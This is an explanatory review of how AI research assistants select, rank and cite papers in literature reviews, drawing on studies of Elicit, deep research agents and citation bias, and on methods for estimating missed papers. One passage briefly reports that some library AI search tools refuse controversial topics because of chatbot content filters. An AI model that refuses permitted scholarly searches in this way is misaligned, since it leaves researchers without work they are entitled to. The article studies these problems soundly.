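# Overreliance on AI research assistants in literature reviews: how selected knowledge spreads unnoticed, and how to check for it

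## What AI research assistants do in a literature review, and why selection is a worry

A literature review describes what published research has found on a question. Most research papers open with a short one, and doctoral theses usually devote a chapter to it. Some reviews are published separately, and doctors and policymakers read them instead of the hundreds of papers they cover. In the past few years, researchers have begun to hand parts of this work to AI research assistants, which are tools that find, rank, summarise or cite scholarly papers. These tools are built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

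Overreliance on such a tool means accepting output that a check would have shown to be wrong or incomplete. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, use the word for reliance on incorrect answers from AI search. In a literature review, incomplete answers matter as much as incorrect ones, because a summary can leave out the most important paper on the subject even when every sentence in it is true.

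The choice of papers affects more than the facts a review reports. Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that citations also place a claim within existing research and let others scrutinise it. In their view, an author who cites a famous article and overlooks the original source credits the wrong person and reveals a limited grasp of the scholarship.

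### Narrative and systematic reviews

In roughly every literature review, the reviewer settles on a question, searches for papers, screens them for relevance, reads what remains and draws a conclusion. In a narrative review, the reviewer relies on judgement throughout, often moves back and forth between steps, and seldom keeps a full record of the search. Much of the search involves following people and references. The reviewer reads a good paper, looks up the works it cites, then looks up the newer works that cite it.

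Before starting a systematic review, the reviewers write down which databases they will search, which search terms they will use, and what a paper must contain to be included. They report this method so that others can repeat it. The search terms usually form a Boolean query, which joins words with AND, OR and NOT, such as "climate change" OR "global warming". Two people commonly screen the results independently and then settle their disagreements. The published review reports how many papers they excluded and why.

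Two measures describe how well a search did:

- Recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers that exist. Medical sources call it sensitivity.
- Precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers found.

Suppose 200 papers bear on a question, and a search returns 500 records, of which 160 are relevant. Recall is 160/200, or 80%, and precision is 160/500, or 32%. A broader query would probably catch some of the missing 40 papers, but it would also return more irrelevant records to screen. Systematic reviewers generally accept the extra screening because they aim to base their conclusions on all the evidence. A narrative reviewer may be content with 30 well-chosen papers out of the 200, but it matters which 30. Reviewers can easily calculate precision from the records they have, but recall is hard to calculate because nobody has a list of the relevant papers that the search missed.

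### How the tools work

When a user asks a chat model for the key papers on a topic and search is not switched on, the model does not consult a catalogue. It generates authors, years and titles piece by piece, as it does any other text, from patterns learned in training. The result may be a real and relevant paper, a real paper that has little to do with the point, or a reference to a work that was never published. There is also no full set of candidate papers to inspect. In one of the four essays in Binz, Alaniz and colleagues' *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West write that the machine first creates the claims, then predicts the citations that might go with similar text. Their description fits a model working without search. Most current chat products can also search the web, and the order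 changes when they do.

A retrieval tool finds papers first and writes afterwards. The technical name is retrieval-augmented generation, and a typical tool works like this:

1. It turns the user's question into a search. Part of that search may be ordinary keywords. Another part is usually an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It scores the records in its index of scholarly papers against the question. A common score for a question *q* and a document *d* is the cosine of the angle between their two lists, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which approaches 1 as the lists point the same way.
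3. It keeps the top-scoring records, sometimes after reordering them by date, citation count or some other signal.
4. It passes the abstracts or passages to a language model, which writes a summary with citations.

Papers can drop out at any of these points. A paper missing from the index will never appear, and one that uses unfamiliar vocabulary may score badly. If an index holds 300 relevant papers and the tool's cut-off lets only 20 through to the model, the recall of the answer cannot exceed 20/300, about 7%, however good the ranking is. The model may then mention only eight of the 20.

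Products differ in what they do with the papers. Zhou and Bishtawi, two product managers who have worked in scholarly publishing, compared four of them in *Keywords Are Not Dead*, a post on the Scholarly Kitchen blog. Elicit combines search by meaning with the extraction of structured data from papers. Consensus tries to answer a research question directly from peer-reviewed studies, Scite sorts citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning, and SciSpace is a more general aid to reading, writing and analysis. A commenter on the post who analyses such systems for clients added that they search different indexes, so even excellent retrieval fails if the service has no access to the key studies. The course page *AI-Assisted Literature Work* teaches students that grounding a model in documents lowers the risk of fabrication but does not eliminate retrieval errors or misreading.

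A deep research agent runs many searches by itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer one. The agent breaks the user's question into smaller ones, searches, reads some of the results, and writes new queries based on what it read. It stops when it estimates that it has enough material or when it reaches a limit on time or computing, and then it writes a cited report. This resembles what a person does in a narrative review, including the weakness that early finds steer later searches. For example, if the first search about a drug turns up mainly cardiology trials, the agent takes its next search terms from those trials and may never find work by kidney specialists who use another name for the same outcome. Some products show a log of the searches, which lets the user see papers that the agent found but did not use, though not papers that no search returned.

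### How many researchers use them

Most researchers now use AI in some form, but few surveys ask about literature reviews in particular. *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025) gives the most direct figures. The publisher surveyed more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries and found that 58% use AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024. It also reported that 61% use AI to find and summarise the latest research and 51% use it to perform literature reviews, but did not state whether these are percentages of all respondents or only of those who use AI. They are probably percentages of AI users, since 61% is more than the share of respondents who use AI at all. In that case, about 35% of all respondents use AI to find and summarise research, and about 30% use it for literature reviews.

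Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports a much higher overall figure, based on an August 2025 survey of 2,430 researchers. Part of the gap comes from how use is defined, since 62% of Wiley's respondents used AI specifically for research and publication tasks, which is close to Elsevier's 58%. Use of mainstream products such as ChatGPT had reached 80%, compared with 25% for specialised research assistants, and on average only 11% of respondents had heard of each specialised tool the survey listed. The typical user in 2025 was therefore asking questions of a general chat product, and the survey does not show whether that product was searching for sources or answering from its training data.

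AI use also varies by field. Oxford University Press asked 2,201 researchers how often they use AI tools in their research, and Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reproduces the answers. About 35% in science, technology and medicine said "frequently", as did nearly the same share in the social sciences. In the arts and humanities, only 18% said "frequently", and another 35% never use them. Three-quarters of those polled had used no agentic AI in the past year. This suggests that only a minority of researchers use deep research agents so far, although some respondents may not think of the research mode in their chat product as an agent.

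Figures from AI companies describe people who are already users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages, with 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study by Google and several universities, surveyed more than 600 scientists, of whom nearly half reported using some form of AI every day. Reading with AI includes more than reviewing a literature with it, and neither headline figure separates out literature reviews.

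### The argument from selection

The worry rests on four premises:

1. An AI research assistant selects. Out of all the papers relevant to a question, it shows, summarises or cites some.
2. The user does not see what the tool left out.
3. The selection enters a published review, because the author cites papers that the tool supplied and cannot cite papers that neither the tool nor the author found.
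4. Later readers build on that review, and so do later models, which train on published text or retrieve it.

If all four hold, researchers in a field can forget a paper without anyone having judged it unimportant. This can happen even if the tool never makes a false statement. A missing paper is harder to notice than a non-existent reference, which a careful reader can look up. Zhou and Bishtawi found that users of AI search often cannot tell whether a result is missing because the index lacks it, the tool misread the question, or the ranking failed. With a Boolean query, they could change a term and see how the results changed.

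For a whole field to suffer, different reviews have to miss the same things, which the premises do not yet show. Suppose ten review authors each have a 30% chance of missing a certain paper. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten rely on one tool that makes the same choice every time, the chance is 30%. Bender, Bergstrom and West raise this concern, writing that widespread use of one or a few models "could undercut epistemic diversity in science". They also complain that the randomness of model output undercuts systematic review. The two complaints conflict to some extent, since a tool whose answers vary will leave different papers out of different reviews. They are compatible if the answers vary only within a small group of papers and the rest of the literature hardly ever appears.

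The argument developed over several years, and its proponents defend different versions. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies the governance of emerging technologies at the University of Michigan, gave an early one in an interview with *Nature* in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Scientific American also published the interview, as *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science*. She granted that scientists would say they know a model is an incomplete tool, useful for starting a literature review, but said such tools "could narrow their field of vision" and that users might struggle to recognise the errors. The models she described gave no sources with their output. She also expected models to be too conservative in recommending peer reviewers, because they are biased towards past data. Her claim is about what individual researchers see, and she did not trace the narrowing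 into later papers.

Abeba Birhane, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, David Leslie and Sandra Wachter discussed a broader set of risks in 2023. Mozilla Foundation's *Science in the age of large language models*, a summary of their article, emphasizes responsible use, good scientific practice and trust in science. Codreanu and colleagues cite the article, along with later work on "illusions of understanding", for the fear that a flood of AI-generated content and hallucinations will strain peer review. Strained peer review is more likely to miss a faulty selection, but that is a different problem from the tool selecting badly.

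In *AI chatbots are already biasing research*, published in *Nature*, Zhicheng Lin (2025) of Yonsei University objected that academics had studied how AI helps people write papers but had neglected how it distorts the literature they choose to cite. Lin's preprint *We need to rein in AI's gatekeeping of science* argues that AI recommendations over-represent highly cited papers and certain demographic groups, and marginalise innovative work. This claim is stronger and more testable than Parthasarathy's. The preprint also calls chatbots "the dominant gateway to scientific information", which goes further than the usage surveys show, at least for literature reviews.

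The Matthew effect is named after the Gospel verse about the rich getting richer. FORRT's *Matthew effect (in science)* defines it as eminent scientists receiving more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Applied to papers, it means that those already much cited tend to attract still more citations. In LSE Impact's *The Matthew effect in AI summary*, Jefferson Pooley argues that AI tools trained on a literature with such unequal attention will carry the inequality into new hierarchies that are harder to audit, according to Feedbagel's summary of the post, *AI research tools risk entrenching academic biases through the Matthew effect*.

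A tool can reproduce the existing inequality in citations or increase it. Suppose two equally good papers have 60 and 40 citations, and 100 new reviews each cite one of them. If the reviews' authors choose in proportion to existing citations, the leading paper's expected share stays at 60%. If they all use a tool that shows only the more cited paper, the counts become 160 and 40, and its share rises to 80%. Pooley's argument applies even in the proportional case, because an old bias persists and now looks neutral. Lin's claim that AI amplifies citation bias requires something closer to the second case, where the more cited paper gets every new citation.

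Bender, Bergstrom and West ask what the consequences are when a generated summary omits important points, and how errors will grow once they become training data for the next model. The second question is more about errors than omissions. It could be extended to omissions, though a model that trains on an incomplete review normally trains on many other texts too, quite possibly including the missing paper.

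### The reply that people select too

No human reviewer reads everything either. People search the databases their library pays for, in the languages they know, and follow references from papers they already admire, which favours well-cited work even without AI. Friendships, rivalries and deadlines can also affect what they read. On this view, showing that an AI tool leaves papers out proves little unless its selection is compared with what the researcher would have found without it. The tool might do worse, do better, or just leave out different papers.

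Eric Schulz and five co-authors defend a general version of this reply in their essay in Binz and colleagues. They see no fundamental difference between working with a language model and working with a research assistant or doctoral student, who may also make errors, plagiarise, fabricate or discriminate. They think no new rules are necessary, because the rules of good practice already require researchers to check what they receive from any source. An AI tool may also widen a search. Zhou and Bishtawi credit AI search with helping people find their way into unfamiliar fields, where they would not know the right keywords.

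The comparison with a human assistant seems right for a single review. If a model finds 70% of the relevant papers and a tired doctoral student finds 60%, the review is better off with the model, and its selectivity would be an odd objection. The comparison is weaker for a whole field, because ten thousand doctoral students do not all rank papers the same way. A human assistant can also usually say why a paper was left out, and does not change overnight without notice. Schulz and his co-authors concede that while revising one of their own papers they could no longer reproduce their first results, probably because the provider had changed the model. They recommend open models that researchers can run themselves. That would keep the version constant, but it would not broaden a narrow selection.

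### Putting the premises to the test

To measure how much a tool leaves out and whether the omissions follow a pattern, researchers need a baseline, a set of relevant papers that does not come from the tool. For *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) used a librarian's methods to build a baseline from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, and compared four widely accessible tools with it. She used a fixed prompt, kept at most 20 records from each run, and tried both plain-language requests and Boolean queries. She repeated the runs to see whether a tool returned the same papers, and checked each record's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, to separate real papers from doubtful ones. Overlap with the baseline gives an estimate of recall, the share of relevant papers a tool finds. However, the 20-record limit caps the overlap when the baseline is larger,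 and the baseline itself may have gaps.

Finding out whether users notice omissions requires an experiment with users. Spatharioti and colleagues ran two online experiments comparing participants who used AI search with those who used traditional search, and looked at their reliance on incorrect output. Experimenters could adapt this to literature reviews by removing an important paper from an AI-written report, giving the report to researchers, and recording who looks for the missing paper. The participants would need to know the field well enough to have a fair chance of noticing the omission.

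Tracing a tool's selections into a published review is harder. Ideally, an investigator would have the tool's output, the author's drafts and the final reference list, and could count how many papers came from the tool and how many the author added or removed. An investigator who has only published reviews must first find out which authors used AI, and journals often do not collect that information. In the Oxford University Press survey, 40% of those who had recently published an article said the journal had not asked whether they used AI.

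Researchers can use citation records to see which papers a new article took from an earlier review, but not whether its author read anything else. It is difficult to trace how incomplete reviews affect later models because companies rarely publish their training data. A laboratory could test this on a small scale by training two models on the same texts, adding a set of incomplete reviews for one of them, and comparing the papers each model recommends.

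To answer the objection that people select too, an investigator would need to compare human reviewers and AI tools on the same question, with a third party judging both against papers that neither supplied. Comparing average recall would not be enough, because two methods can each find 80% of the literature and miss completely different papers. If every user of a tool misses the same 20%, the investigator can detect this only by running many reviews and comparing which papers they missed.

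## Searching: measuring what the tool missed

### Where papers drop out

An AI tool can miss a relevant paper because its index lacks the paper, the query doesn't retrieve it, or the tool ranks it too low. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) reported counts that show where Elicit lost papers. They took four finished reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction, and put each review's question to Elicit in February and March 2025. Elicit kept the 500 records it ranked most relevant, then screened them against inclusion criteria that Lau and Golder adjusted to match the original review.

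The four reviews had included 195 publications between them. Elicit selected 70 of these and lost the other 125. Adding up the counts for the four topics gives this breakdown:

| Where Elicit lost the paper | Papers | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| The index did not contain it | 15 | 12% |
| The index contained it, but it was not among the 500 records | 76 | 61% |
| It was among the 500, but Elicit rejected it at screening | 34 | 27% |

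Few of the papers Elicit missed were therefore missed because of gaps in Semantic Scholar, the index of more than 126 million papers that it searched. The proportion varied by topic, as Semantic Scholar lacked five of the 12 fertility papers that Elicit missed but none of the 21 on breast reconstruction. Conventional databases have gaps too. Elicit found four fertility trials that the original reviewers had missed, and none of them were in MEDLINE or Embase, the two main medical databases.

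A tool can miss a paper in its own index because of a paywall. If it can read only the title and abstract, it cannot match a search to a finding that appears only in the full text. Of the 76 papers that Elicit overlooked in its own index, 51 were open access, so paywalls do not explain most of the losses here. But paywalls may become a bigger problem. The librarian Aaron Tay warns in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that tools such as Elicit and Consensus depend on abstracts and full text that publishers now have a commercial reason to close off.

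Language can exclude papers too. An index may hold few journals in Portuguese or Chinese, and a question in English may match an abstract in another language poorly. Reviewers also set language limits. Elicit offered three reviews on vaping that did not qualify because they were not available in English. A reviewer who reads another language can ask the tool the same question in that language and count the relevant papers that the English search missed.

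Many tools rewrite the question before they search. In *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, Tay asked three library products about the "impact of climate change on biodiversity". The Web of Science assistant wrote a Boolean query with three groups of synonyms, for climate change, biodiversity and impact. Scopus AI added groups for conservation, habitats and adaptation, and joined all six with AND. A paper on species loss in a warming lake that uses none of the listed words for conservation would match the Web of Science query but not the Scopus one. Scopus AI also runs a search by meaning, which might still find the paper, but the user cannot tell from the query whether it did. Tay has also found library search tools that refuse some controversial topics because of content filters designed for chatbots.

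Ranking then limits how much of the result the user sees. The Web of Science assistant shows eight papers. Elicit shows 500, but its screening was inconsistent near the threshold. It rejected one breast reconstruction paper that met every criterion and scored 4.8, while accepting others with the same score. It also treated two copies of a single physical activity paper as different studies, scored them 4.1 and 4.8, and included only one.

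### Searches that change between runs

A Boolean search of a database is repeatable because each record either matches the query or does not. Anyone with access can run the same query and get the same records, unless the database has changed.

A natural-language search can return different results even when the question and the index stay the same. If a model writes the query, it may write it differently next time. In Tay's informal tests, the Web of Science assistant and its counterpart in the library system Primo wrote a different query about one time in five, and Scopus AI about one time in two. Search by meaning often adds some variation too. Comparing a question with millions of embeddings is slow, so many systems use a faster method that finds the nearest ones only approximately.

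When the tool displays its query, a user can save it and repeat the search exactly, even if the assistant later writes a different query. Tay ran the Web of Science assistant's query in the ordinary database and got the same eight papers in the same order. The query may still be poor. In *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*, Tay judges that model-written Boolean queries are not yet reliable enough to replace those of expert searchers.

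Kudelka's audit compared four tools with a librarian's baseline and reached a similar conclusion. Over sixteen runs, plain-language prompts often returned fewer records than requested and overlapped little with the baseline. When the tools wrote Boolean queries for Scopus, more runs finished and more of the records could be checked, but repeated runs still produced different sets of papers. Checking the references one by one would not reveal this problem, because every record in a list can be correct even when the list changes from run to run.

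Boolean queries do not help if the tool cannot interpret them. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* (2025) describes a test on four glaucoma reviews. For one review, Elicit found 15 of the 30 studies from a plain phrase but none from a Boolean query on the same subject. Zhou and Bishtawi also found that AI search tools often ignore or misinterpret Boolean operators and quotation marks.

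Deep research agents have more opportunities to diverge, since each search depends on what the agent has already read. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents given identical queries vary in their findings and citations. The user may also not know which model did the work. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a meta-analysis that used Elicit for part of its search, discloses that the platform chose the model for each task and that the reviewers did not control the choice.

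### How much the tools find

In the published tests, AI search tools have usually found a small part of what human searchers found. Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, summarised 18 studies of 22 tools as part of a continuously updated review for a US health research agency. Median recall was 17% and median precision 7%. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so users can infer little from the median about how a particular tool will perform on a particular question.

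Lau and Golder's results show how much the topic matters. They counted as relevant everything in the original review plus the eligible papers that only Elicit found:

| Review | Elicit recall | Original recall | Elicit precision | Original precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 14.7% |
| Physical activity | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
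| Breast reconstruction | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.7% |

They suggest that Elicit did best on fertility treatment because drug reviews have clear criteria, whereas the two public health questions were harder to define. The precision comparison is biased towards Elicit, because its figures describe the list after screening, while those for the original reviews describe the raw search results that people then had to screen. Elicit's screening also lowered its recall. If a person had correctly screened the 500 records for each topic, recall over all four would have been about 56% instead of 39%.

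Elicit has changed since then, so the 2025 figures should not be read as the current product's performance. It now offers repeatable keyword searches alongside search by meaning and gathers up to 40,000 papers from several sources, including PubMed. The company claims 95% recall. It also reports that, in a separate test on biomedical questions with known answer papers, the updated search found 60.3% of those papers within the first 50 results, compared with 47.4% for keyword search in the open index OpenAlex. The company's figures come from different tasks and do not show how the new version would do on Lau and Golder's four reviews.

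Deep research agents did poorly on *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether they can find the papers that experts cited on a topic. The best of seven, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9%. A retest with three newer agents raised the best figure only to 25.1%, mainly because they listed more papers, which lowered their precision.

Human searches also miss papers. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (2017) reports that Embase and MEDLINE, together with either Google Scholar or Web of Science, found 96% of the relevant papers across a whole collection of reviews. For any single review, the chance of missing more than 5% of the relevant papers was still 30% to 33%. AI tools can fill some of these gaps. Across four topics, Elicit found 11 eligible papers that the original searches had missed. One was a transport study that a database contained but the reviewers' filter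 for economic research had removed. In *Searching smarter, not harder* (2026), a case study of a theory-driven review, Undermind and Scite also found relevant studies whose titles and abstracts did not use the expected terms.

### A large gain, and a dispute about the yardstick

Following references can improve recall far more than better keywords can. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) took 250 computer science papers from June 2025, removed their bibliographies, and tried to recover the cited papers. The models they used could not have memorised the answers, because their training data ended before any of the 250 papers appeared. In the baseline, a model wrote keyword queries and sent them to the arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar APIs. The full pipeline then followed references from the papers it had found, up to three steps away, and ranked everything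 by relevance.

The table gives recall at different list lengths. PaSa and ScholarQA are existing AI research assistants, and the last row shows the version of the pipeline that ranks by embeddings.

| Method | First 20 results | First 100 | First 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| PaSa | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.8% |
| ScholarQA | 7.7% | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| Full pipeline | 9.6% | 22.2% | 51.9% |

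With longer lists, keyword search levelled off at about 15% of the target papers, while the pipeline passed 80% within 10,000 results. Sahu and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude gain, or about tenfold, but the multiple depends on the length of the list. It is about 27-fold at 1,000 results and more than fivefold when comparing the highest share each method reached. The figure at 1,000 exaggerates the benefit of following references, because the pipeline also ranked its results and the keyword baseline did not. The pipeline also started from a whole finished paper, which most people beginning a review do not have. Its list of 1,000 results contained half of the target papers but had a precision of only 1.9%, so the user still has a lot of screening to do.

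Sahu and colleagues also question whether the papers that authors cite are the right target. They asked a language model to rate each cited paper's relevance to the topic of the citing paper from 0 to 5. Only 51% of the human citations scored 3 or more, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers at the top of the two best AI rankings, for lists of equal length. Human citations were also more often to work by an author of the citing paper, at 5.1% compared with roughly 2% in those rankings.

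Many of the low-scoring citations were sensible. Authors cited PyTorch because they had used the software, or the Adam algorithm because they had trained a model with it. The judge had only the cited paper's title and abstract, which don't show why the author needed it. It also gave higher scores to papers on similar topics, which are roughly what the best rankings were built to find, so their high scores are partly a product of the test. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked the judge against human ratings, and their sample covers one field. The result is good evidence that a reference list differs from a list of papers on the topic, but it only weakly supports the claim that the AI's list is better.

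This can make a recall figure too low or too high. Suppose an article cites 40 papers, of which 20 are on its topic and 20 cover software, standard methods and the like. A tool that finds 16 of the 20 on-topic papers and none of the others scores 16/40, or 40%, although it found 80% of what a topical search should find. If the authors also overlooked another 40 on-topic papers, and the tool found only four of those, its recall on the topic is 20/60, or 33%. The published figure would be 40% in both cases.

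Even so, the objection could explain only part of the agents' low recall in *TaxoBench*. If half of the expert-cited papers were off topic and everything o3 found was on topic, its recall would rise only to about 42%. The objection is weaker still for tests based on systematic reviews, where reviewers included each study because it met written criteria. Those lists can be incomplete, but they contain few papers included for other reasons.

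### Testing with papers already known

A researcher cannot learn from any of these studies how a tool will do on a new question. The cheapest way to find out is to see whether it returns papers that the researcher already knows to be relevant. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, set out a version for Boolean searches, which they call benchmarking. It needs only small changes for an AI tool:

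1. Before searching, the reviewer collects relevant papers from earlier reviews, colleagues, personal files and reference lists, and preferably has an expert check the set. The papers should not come from the database or tool under test.
2. The reviewer looks up each paper by DOI or title to see whether the index contains it.
3. The reviewer runs the search without telling the tool about the known papers, exports the results and matches them by DOI.
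4. The share found is the relative recall, so called because it is relative to the known set. The reviewer then reads the missed papers to see why the search failed and changes the search accordingly.

Suppose the reviewer knows 25 papers, the index contains 20 of them, and the tool returns 14. The tool found 70% of the papers it could have found (14/20) and 56% of the whole set (14/25). Lagisz and colleagues remove papers missing from the index before calculating, which is right for judging the query. The 56% figure is more useful for deciding whether another source is necessary.

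A small set gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the tool finds 14 of 20 papers, its recall on similar papers could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Lagisz and colleagues found no agreed minimum size for a set. Developers of standard search filters have used sets of 15 to 1,347 papers.

The test set also has to be representative, which is harder with a language model than with a database. Tay asked a model for datasets on a subject and watched it search for one by a name it had learned in training. A model may find famous papers in the same way and miss less well-known ones. A good test set therefore includes some papers that are rarely cited, come from neighbouring fields, or use unusual vocabulary. If the papers are taken from earlier reviews that also missed the obscure studies, the test will overstate recall.

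Few reviewers report doing any of this. Lagisz and colleagues found one mention of such a test in 100 systematic reviews from many fields, and one in 100 protocols from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews.

### Repeating the search

The reviewer should next repeat the request in a new session, and then ask the question in different words. Aaron Tay used this design for *Does Agentic Deep Search Converge?* (2026), a talk on whether Undermind and the open-source AI2 Paper Finder return the same core papers each time. The reviewer can measure overlap by dividing the number of papers that both runs found by the number of different papers found by either. If two runs return 50 papers each and share 35, they found 65 different papers, and the overlap is 35/65, or 54%.

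If the overlap between runs is low, one run is not enough, and the reviewer should pool several and screen all the results. It helps to calculate the overlap again for the relevant papers alone, because two runs may differ only in the irrelevant ones. High overlap does not show that the search is complete, since a tool can miss the same paper every time.

### Estimating what every search missed

Checking whether a search finds papers already known to be relevant tests only that search. To estimate how many relevant papers all the searches together have missed, reviewers can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then checks how many fish in the next catch are marked. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) applied the same reasoning to literature searches in *Use of the capture-recapture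 technique*.

Suppose a database search finds 80 relevant papers and an AI tool finds 60, with 40 in common. The database search found 40 of the tool's 60 papers, or two-thirds. If those 60 are a fair sample of the literature, the database search found about two-thirds of everything, and 80 is two-thirds of 120. In general:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 80 × 60 / 40 = 120

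Together the two searches found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 different papers, so they missed about 20. The counts must include only papers judged relevant after screening, since irrelevant results would distort the overlap.

For small numbers, Spoor and colleagues recommend Chapman's version of the formula, (A + 1)(B + 1)/(both + 1) − 1. Here it gives 119.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 105 to 134, so the searches may have missed as few as 5 papers or as many as 34. Spoor and colleagues got a much tighter estimate when they looked for clinical trials in one diabetes journal by searching MEDLINE and going through the issues by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials in total, about two of which both methods had missed. The methods missed trials for unrelated reasons, the hand searcher through oversight and MEDLINE through poor indexing.

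The formula assumes that finding a paper by one method makes it neither more nor less likely that the other will find it. Two searches of the same index break this assumption, because both miss every paper outside it. Suppose there are 200 relevant papers, but the shared index holds only 120. The database search finds two-thirds of the 120, which is 80, and the AI tool finds half, which is 60. If the searches are independent within the index, they will have about 40 papers in common, and the formula gives 120. This is the correct number of relevant papers in the index, but it leaves out the 80 outside it.

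The estimate can also be too low when the indexes differ, because papers with clear titles and standard vocabulary are easy for both methods to find, which makes the overlap larger than chance would produce. Two runs of one AI tool are an especially bad pair for this reason. The estimate is too high if the two sources share few papers because they specialise in different material, such as journal articles and government reports. The best pair would use different indexes and different methods but cover the same kinds of literature. Such a pair is becoming harder to arrange as AI tools add PubMed, which reviewers usually search anyway.

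Lau and Golder's breast reconstruction figures can be used to estimate how many papers both searches missed. The original search found 41 eligible papers and Elicit found 16. Twelve of these were the same, so together they found 45. The original search had 91% recall when measured against those 45, but it found only 12 of Elicit's 16, or 75%. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 54, so there may be about nine eligible papers that neither search found, although the interval for that number runs from zero to about 20.

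More complicated models allow for dependence between several databases, but their estimates can differ. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two reviews in which researchers compared a model chosen by hand with one built by an algorithm. The estimates of missing papers were 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other. It is safer to treat such an estimate as a rough warning that papers are missing than as a count of them.

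### Following citations and deciding when to stop

If the estimate suggests that many papers are missing, the reviewer can follow citations backwards and forwards from the relevant papers already found. This finds papers that use terms none of the queries included, and Sahu and colleagues' results suggest that it can add a great deal. But it tends to lead to well-cited work and stay within one research community, so the starting papers should come from different groups and periods and include some that only one of the searches found.

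Reviewers have no single recall threshold for deciding when to stop searching. Lau and Golder cite 90% as the minimum for a systematic review, while Lagisz and colleagues leave the threshold to the review team. On the related problem of when to stop screening, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) argues that reviewers should be able to say how confident they are that they have reached a given recall. Capture-recapture can inform the decision to stop. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* describes a test of this on a review of decision aids for osteoporosis, with searches of four databases.

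In the example above, 100 papers out of an estimated 120 is 83%, which is too low for a systematic review. Suppose that following citations adds 12 relevant papers, and following the citations of those 12 adds only one more. The total is now 113, or 94% of the estimate. If the search also returns at least 90% of the known papers, and rewording the question finds no new relevant ones, the reviewer can reasonably stop. If the searches all used one index, the reviewer should try another source first, because the estimate of 120 is probably too low.

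A narrative reviewer can stop searching sooner. In *Better AI Search Rubrics*, Tay points out that repeatability is crucial for a systematic review but may matter much less for a student essay on a familiar topic. A narrative reviewer may be able to stop once they have searched a new source in a different way and found no paper that would change the argument. The fact that a deep research agent has stopped does not replace this check, because the agent may have reached its limit.

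## Choosing references: why models favour the same papers

Once a search produces candidates, the reviewer or the tool has to choose among them. A language model can also skip the search and name references from memory. Researchers first noticed a strong preference for famous papers in references that models named from memory. A 2026 experiment then found that models also share preferences when they choose from a fixed list with no sign of which papers are famous.

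### References named from memory

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. The researchers gave GPT-4, without web access, the opening of each paper with anonymous markers in place of the citations, and asked it to suggest a reference for every marker. About 64% of its suggestions matched a real paper in Semantic Scholar. Those papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the references chosen by the human authors. The gap remained after controlling for year, title length, number of authors and venue, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced similar results.

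Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger audit in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They sampled 10,000 papers from leading journals in all fields, gave GPT-4o each paper's abstract and publication details, and asked it to name as many references as the paper really had, 274,951 in total. About 43% of the references it named existed. Of these, roughly 90% were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. In the human reference lists, the top 1% made up less than half that share. GPT-4o therefore increased the existing inequality in citations, at least in these lists.

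Only 9% of GPT-4o's real references appeared in the citing paper's own reference list, so it was not reciting memorised bibliographies. However, 29% of its real references came up for more than one of the 10,000 papers. It also favoured papers with short titles and few authors, and it suggested fewer works by the citing paper's own authors than human researchers cite.

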